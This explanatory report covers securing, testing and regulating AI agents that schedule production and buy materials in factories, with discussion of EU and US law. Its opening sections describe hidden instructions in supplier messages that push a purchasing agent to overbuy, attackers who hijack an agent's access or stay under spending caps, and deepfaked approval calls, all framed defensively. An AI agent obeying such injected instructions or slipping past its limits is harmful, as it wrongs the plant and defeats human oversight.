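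One way to limit tampering is to divide the work between an agent and ordinary code. The agent can read suppliers' messages and fill in a short form with the order number, part, quantity and delivery date, but it cannot buy anything. Ordinary code then compares the form with the original purchase order. The form has no field for a hidden instruction to buy more, although a false delivery date could still get through.

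This is an example of least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. ASD's ACSC illustrates the risk of excessive access with a hypothetical purchasing agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker's actions appear to come from a trusted agent.

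Each agent therefore needs its own identity, with its own login and keys. If three agents share one login, anyone who steals the password can reach everything that any of them can, and nobody can tell from the logs which agent placed an order. CISA adds that the logs should distinguish AI identities from those of people and ordinary machines. Agents also should not be able to edit the logs. Even accurate logs cannot reveal an attacker who uses a stolen identity carefully, so the plant should compare the logs with outside records, such as suppliers' order confirmations.

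Separated networks limit how far an attacker can get. CISA recommends that the OT network push data out to AI systems, if possible over one-way links, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. This suits an agent that only predicts failures or recommends schedules. But an agent that moves jobs in the MES has to send requests into the OT network, because the MES is part of it. A reasonable compromise is a gateway that accepts only a few exact requests, such as "move this job to that machine", and applies the action limits before passing them on. The US National Security Agency goes further in its October 2026 guidance for defence-related OT. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the agency tells owners to assume that attackers may already be inside the network and to keep verifying every user, device and communication.

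Action limits also help here, since a hidden message cannot override a fixed spending cap. However, an attacker who knows the cap can stay just below it for months. Attackers can also target human approval. Help Net Security notes that plants often approve changes by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice, and one in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfakes used to deceive site staff. A supervisor who gets such a call should ring back on a known number or confirm the change in the system.

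### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, the main official advice on AI in OT, is voluntary and meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Besides the measures above, it advises limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change control logic, the guidance calls for a person to step in when triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state. On lathe 5, a technician might have to confirm any speed above 1,200 rpm, any change while the vibration and motor-current readings disagree, and the first run after a repair. Such checks suit occasional decisions but are too slow to prevent harm that follows within a second.

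The nearest successor is the May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, which covers agents in much more detail but mainly in office IT. For OT, it refers readers back to the 2025 document, so neither document fully covers an agent that reschedules production. The newer guidance is also stricter than current practice in some factories, since it tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet it also recommends safeguards for riskier tasks, with several agents approving actions of moderate consequence, and several agents and a person approving the most serious. Approval by several agents may add little if they all run on the same model, for the same reason that voting did not help in the Beer Game study.

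## Testing, safety cases and legal duties

Action limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but the plant still has to decide whether the agent is good enough to act without approval within those limits. To decide, the plant needs test results and a clear argument for how they support the decision. The law adds duties that depend on what the agent controls.

### Verification, validation and assurance

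Verification checks that a system meets its specification. For example, suppose the specification for the scheduling agent forbids any move that delays another order by more than an hour. Engineers try 500 moves and confirm that the software blocks every one that breaks the rule.

Validation checks whether the specification suits the plant. This one does not, because one customer's truck leaves at 8:00. An order that is 20 minutes late waits until the next day, and the plant could lose the customer even if the agent follows its rule perfectly.

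Assurance is justified confidence that a system is good enough for a stated use, such as resequencing jobs on lathes 4 to 6 during the day. It draws on both verification and validation. Because assurance applies only to the stated use, a plant needs new evidence before it extends an agent to other equipment, as the earlier tests on bearings and motors showed.

### From replay to full release

A plant can gather evidence in stages and give the agent more power at each one:

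| Stage | What the plant does | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Gives the agent the data from past disruptions | How the plant would have reacted to different decisions |
| Simulation with injected faults | Lets the agent run a model of the plant while engineers break things in it | Faults that nobody thought to inject, and errors in the model |
| Shadow mode | Gives the agent live data and records its choices while a planner runs the plant | The effects of the agent's own actions |
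| Limited release | Lets the agent act on a few machines within tight limits | Behaviour in rare events or across the whole plant |
| Full release | Lets the agent act wherever its permissions allow | Whether it will stay reliable as the plant changes |

Replay is inexpensive, but the records contain only the results of what people did. Suppose lathe 4 failed last March and the planner waited for the repair. If the agent moves the lot to lathe 5 in the replay, the records don't show how lathe 5 would have performed. Replay can also make an agent look better than it is. In the earlier example of the loose connector, the maintenance agent corrected its repair estimate at 10:20. If the database keeps only the latest value, the replayed agent will plan at 10:00 using the corrected estimate, which nobody had until 10:20. The plant therefore has to store timestamped copies of its data.

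Simulation can test how an agent handles the consequences of its own decisions. Engineers can add silent faults, late sensor data, duplicate orders or a supplier's message with hidden instructions. These cases matter more than extra routine ones. In Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory, all three arrangements of agents completed every single order, and their performance differed only on the harder challenges.

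Shadow mode exposes the agent to the delays and gaps in live data. However, the plant follows the planner's decisions, so the agent's next choice responds to a situation that its own plan would not have produced. An agent whose small errors would build up over a shift may look good because the plant never acts on them. A disagreement with the planner is also not necessarily an error. If the two differ on 60 of 300 disruptions, someone has to judge those 60, preferably without knowing which plan is the agent's, as well as a sample of the 240 on which they agree.

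A limited release is the first test with real consequences. Its results may be better than later ones, because staff watch a new system closely and the agent does not yet compete with other lines for the same backup machine. Plant managers should decide beforehand which results would justify expanding the release and which would justify ending it. Otherwise, a few good weeks may persuade everyone to expand it too soon.

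### Three thousand disruptions

Suppose the plant wants to show that the agent mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 disruptions. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5% when p is 1 in 1,000:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A convenient approximation is 3/p. At three disruptions a day, the test takes almost 1,000 days:

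| Claim to be shown | Successes in a row | Time at three a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2.7 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 27 years |

Even a good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that mishandles 1 disruption in 2,000 has half the permitted failure rate, but it has only a 22% chance of handling 2,995 in a row correctly. A test designed from the start to allow one failure needs about 4,740 disruptions.

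The calculation assumes that the disruptions are independent and resemble those the agent will face later. If only 15 of the 2,995 are demand spikes, handling all 15 correctly shows only that the agent mishandles fewer than about 18% of spikes. The calculation also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice half, the plant needs about 6,000 apparent successes.

A model update may invalidate the count of earlier successes, because a different system achieved them. If the supplier changes the model every 90 days, each version faces about 270 disruptions. Handling all of them correctly shows only that the version mishandles fewer than about 1 in 90. The plant can ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. After an update, it can replay stored disruptions to see whether the decisions have changed. If the decisions match, the plant can keep some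 confidence in the earlier results, but it learns little about rare cases missing from the stored disruptions.

### What simulation and action limits add

A typical session in Grumbach and Görlitz's tests took 44.5 seconds. At that speed, an agent could work through 3,000 simulated disruptions in about 37 hours. Handling them all correctly would establish the 1-in-1,000 result for the simulator. To apply that result to the real plant, engineers have to show that the simulator predicts what happens there, for instance by comparing simulated and actual finishing times during the limited release. Field trials then mainly test the simulator, which requires far fewer trials than establishing the result in the plant directly.

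Action limits help in a different way, by reducing how reliable the agent itself has to be:

rate of harmful decisions = share of disruptions the agent gets wrong × share of those errors that the limits let through

If the agent gets fewer than 1 in 50 disruptions wrong and the limits let through fewer than 1 in 20 of those errors, fewer than 1 in 1,000 disruptions lead to an unblocked error. The plant can test the agent and the limits separately. The agent must handle 183 field disruptions without an error, and the limits must block all of 72 injected errors. Each result then has 97.5% confidence, which gives at least 95% for the two together. At three disruptions a day, the field trial takes 61 days instead of 1,000.

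This shortcut works only if the injected errors resemble the agent's real ones. If engineers inject only absurdly large orders, a spending cap will block all 72 but will not stop a $40 order for seals made of the wrong rubber.

### A safety case for resequencing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A plant claiming that "the agent may resequence jobs without approval" first has to narrow the claim, for example to unstarted jobs on lathes 4 to 6 during the day shift, with one fixed version of the model. The agent must keep each job on the same lathe and cannot change the next two hours of the schedule. In this example, "acceptably" means that resequencing adds no danger to people and that the agent's errors make a customer's order late in fewer than 1 in 1,000 disruptions. The second condition concerns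 business harm, but the same form of argument works for it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No order of jobs puts people in danger | A risk assessment of each job on each lathe, and interlock tests | A technician cleans a lathe during a gap in the schedule without locking off its power |
| The agent can only resequence | Attempts from its login to change speeds, close work orders and buy parts, all refused | Someone later widens its permissions |
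| The lathes can run every accepted sequence | A code check that rejects 200 sequences with known faults | The database lacks a constraint |
| The agent rarely makes an order late | 183 field disruptions and 72 injected errors | Real errors are harder to block than injected ones |
| Staff can restore the old sequence in time | A monthly drill | Nobody notices the bad sequence |
| The evidence still applies to the agent in use | A fixed model version and a weekly replay | The supplier changes the model without notice |

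The database behind the third sub-claim is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose lathes 4 and 5 share a hoist that heavy castings need, and nobody has recorded this. The agent may schedule heavy castings on both lathes at once. The code check will accept the sequence and the simulator will run it, because both use the same database. The 72 injected errors will not reveal the omission either if engineers generated them from the same list of constraints. The limits do not block errors of this kind, so the only evidence left is the field trial, which supports 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 1,000.

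The claim therefore fails as it stands. The plant could have operators check the recorded constraints against the shop floor, or it could keep requiring approval for jobs that use shared equipment and let the agent resequence the rest. The main benefit of writing a safety case is finding gaps like this one. People who want the agent released are less likely to find them, so someone else should be assigned to look for flaws in the argument.

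### Functional safety and learned components

The first sub-claim relies on interlocks, which belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering for protective functions that must work when needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machines, uses performance levels from a to e. If the guard interlock on lathe 5 has to reach performance level d, it must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

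Engineers could not show that the interlock is reliable enough by watching it, since that would take about 340 years without a failure. They instead calculate its hardware failure rate from data on the parts and from the use of duplicate channels. For software, they follow a strict process that traces each requirement through the design and code to a test.

A learned component fits this process badly. No particular line of code in a neural network implements the requirement "stop if a hand is inside the guard", so engineers cannot trace the requirement to code and inspect it in the usual way. The network's accuracy on test data holds only for similar inputs, and retraining can change its response to all of them at once.

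Learned components may still be justified in some safety functions, because hand-written rules are poor at tasks such as recognising a person in a camera image. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The second arrangement is better for a factory agent, because even an agent as unpredictable as a language model would not weaken the interlock.

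A technical report contains information rather than requirements, so a supplier cannot certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the TS 22440 series, which they say includes specific details on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed in April 2026.

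### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some copies still give the original text's date of 14 January, but the European Commission's *Guidance to the Member States for the collection of the data* (2024) uses the corrected date.

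Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, but a plant can become one. The term includes a company that builds machinery for its own use, and "machinery" includes several machines arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole. A plant that links a robot and a lathe into one automatic cell has probably created such a whole, and its risk assessment must then cover how the two interact. Using an agent to send jobs to separate lathes probably does not create one.

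Software is a safety component if it is meant to fulfil a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and a company sells it separately from the machine. The machine must also be able to work without it or with a normal component in its place. An agent that resequences jobs to ship pumps on time has no safety function, and neither does one that predicts bearing wear to avoid downtime. But a similar predictor is a safety component if a company sells it separately to stop a press before the brake fails and injures the operator.

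Even when the agent is not a safety component, the manufacturer must design the machine it controls so that neither a connected or remote device nor a change to the machine's settings can cause a hazardous situation. A lathe sold under the new rules should therefore not run at a dangerous speed, whatever command the agent sends. A machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention only if this creates no hazard. If a machine's own behaviour changes through learning, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

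Connecting an agent to an older machine can also trigger the new rules if it is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Resequencing jobs would not normally qualify, but running a lathe so fast that it needs a stronger mounting could. The company that made the change would then take on the manufacturer's duties.

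An outside body must assess learning systems that perform safety functions if their behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". When such a system is built into a machine, the body assesses only the system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The wording leaves room for dispute over whether the requirement covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze. The Commission's official guide may settle this, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the official guide's editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026. The Machinery Expert Group endorsed other chapters in November, including one on protection against tampering. Machine-tool makers had asked for more time on that subject,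 and CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) urged the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest product duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or itself the regulated product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed these rules in July 2026.

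Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if it has a safety function *or* if its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control does not qualify, except where its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling a dangerous system an optimiser. The exception does not mention property, so an agent that could only ruin castings probably falls outside the definition.

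The requirement for an outside assessment narrows the category further. Ordinary lathes are not on the Machinery Regulation's list of machines that need special assessment procedures. Manually loaded metal presses are on it, but their makers can generally avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

| What the agent does | Safety component under the Machinery Regulation? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
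|---|---|---|
| Resequences jobs or buys castings | No | No |
| Predicts bearing wear to avoid downtime | No | Normally no |
| Stops a press when it predicts brake failure | Yes, if sold separately for this purpose | Yes, if an outside body must assess it |
| Changes a lathe's speed | Normally no | Only if its failure would endanger people and an outside body must assess it |
| Gives jobs to workers according to their individual error rates | No | Yes, under the employment rules |

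The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A scheduling agent falls under this entry if it assigns a lot to Maria because she makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues, but not if it only assigns the lot to lathe 5. Employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign competent people to oversee it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for these duties.

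The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

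Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this move leaves AI safety components in machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record of why. The criticism is fair on matters such as the quality of training data, which the Machinery Regulation does not yet cover in similar detail. But the regulation already requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to record data on their safety decisions. It also requires manufacturers to prevent control-system errors from creating hazards. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for other regulated products to the same date in 2028, so the move itself will cause a longer gap only if the Commission misses its deadline.

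### What governs a scheduling or purchasing agent

An agent that only schedules jobs or buys materials therefore normally falls outside both the safety-component rules and the high-risk category. Other law still applies to it, and the AI Act itself requires companies that supply or use AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the level of risk. Since August 2026, AI suppliers have also had to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This can affect a purchasing agent that emails a factory's suppliers. An agent that only applies rules written by people is generally not an AI system under the Act.

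Contract law matters more to a purchasing agent. Under the US federal E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract does not lose legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company. A plant therefore cannot count on getting out of an order for 1,000 castings by arguing that no employee read it. Its best protections are the agent's action limits and the cancellation terms agreed with the foundry.

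The plant may have a claim against the agent's supplier, depending largely on their contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury and certain other losses, but a factory can't use it to claim for lost production.

### Workplace safety in the United States and Britain

Employers must keep workers safe whether or not a law classes the agent as a safety component. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. More specific federal standards require guards on dangerous machinery and control of hazardous energy during servicing. Under the energy standard, known as lockout/tagout, a worker isolates the machine and applies a lock or tag,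 which normally only that worker may remove. In the earlier example of a technician injured when lathe 4 restarted, the lock would still have had to be removed before the restart, even if an agent had closed the work order.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to provide safe equipment and safe "systems of work", so far as is reasonably practicable. A schedule is part of a system of work. If an agent allows five minutes for a lathe tool change that takes fifteen, and operators start skipping the guard check, the employer may have broken the law even though the agent is not connected to the lathe's controls. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Test results and an honest safety case can help the employer prove this.

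Under the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, restarting a machine, or changing its speed in a way that increases the risk, generally requires a deliberate action on a control. The rule exempts the normal operating cycle of an automatic device. An agent's command to restart a lathe after a repair is hard to fit within that exemption, which is a good reason to leave the restart to a person.

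### Monitoring after release

An agent can get worse without any change to its software, for example because the plant adds a product, a supplier becomes slower, or experienced operators leave. This gradual loss of fit between a system and its surroundings is called drift.

Suppose the agent makes 100 moves a week and planners normally reverse two of them. Four reversals in a week could easily be chance. Seven or more would occur by chance only about once in four years, so seven is a reasonable alarm level. If the share of bad moves tripled, this alarm would usually sound within three weeks. But planners reverse only the bad moves they notice, so someone should still examine a random sample of moves.

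Two other checks do not depend on the planners' attention. The plant can compare the agent's predicted finishing times with the actual ones, and it can give the agent the same 100 stored disruptions every week. A sudden change in the agent's answers suggests that the supplier has changed the model. The agent should then only make recommendations until the plant has repeated the tests. Under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system already in use before the new duties start is generally exempt from them, but it loses this exemption if its design later changes significantly.

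Staff should report near misses as well as accidents. If an operator spots the wrong fixture a minute before the cut, the report can expose a missing constraint without anything having been damaged. The plant should send a copy of each report to the agent's supplier, because other customers may have the same fault.

Authorities mostly require reports of injuries, whatever their cause. American employers must report a work-related death within 8 hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. British employers must report deaths and specified serious injuries without delay. They have 15 days to report injuries that keep someone from normal work for more than seven days. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death. This duty does not cover an agent that only does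 scheduling, so an accident report may never mention that an agent set the schedule unless the plant decides to record it.
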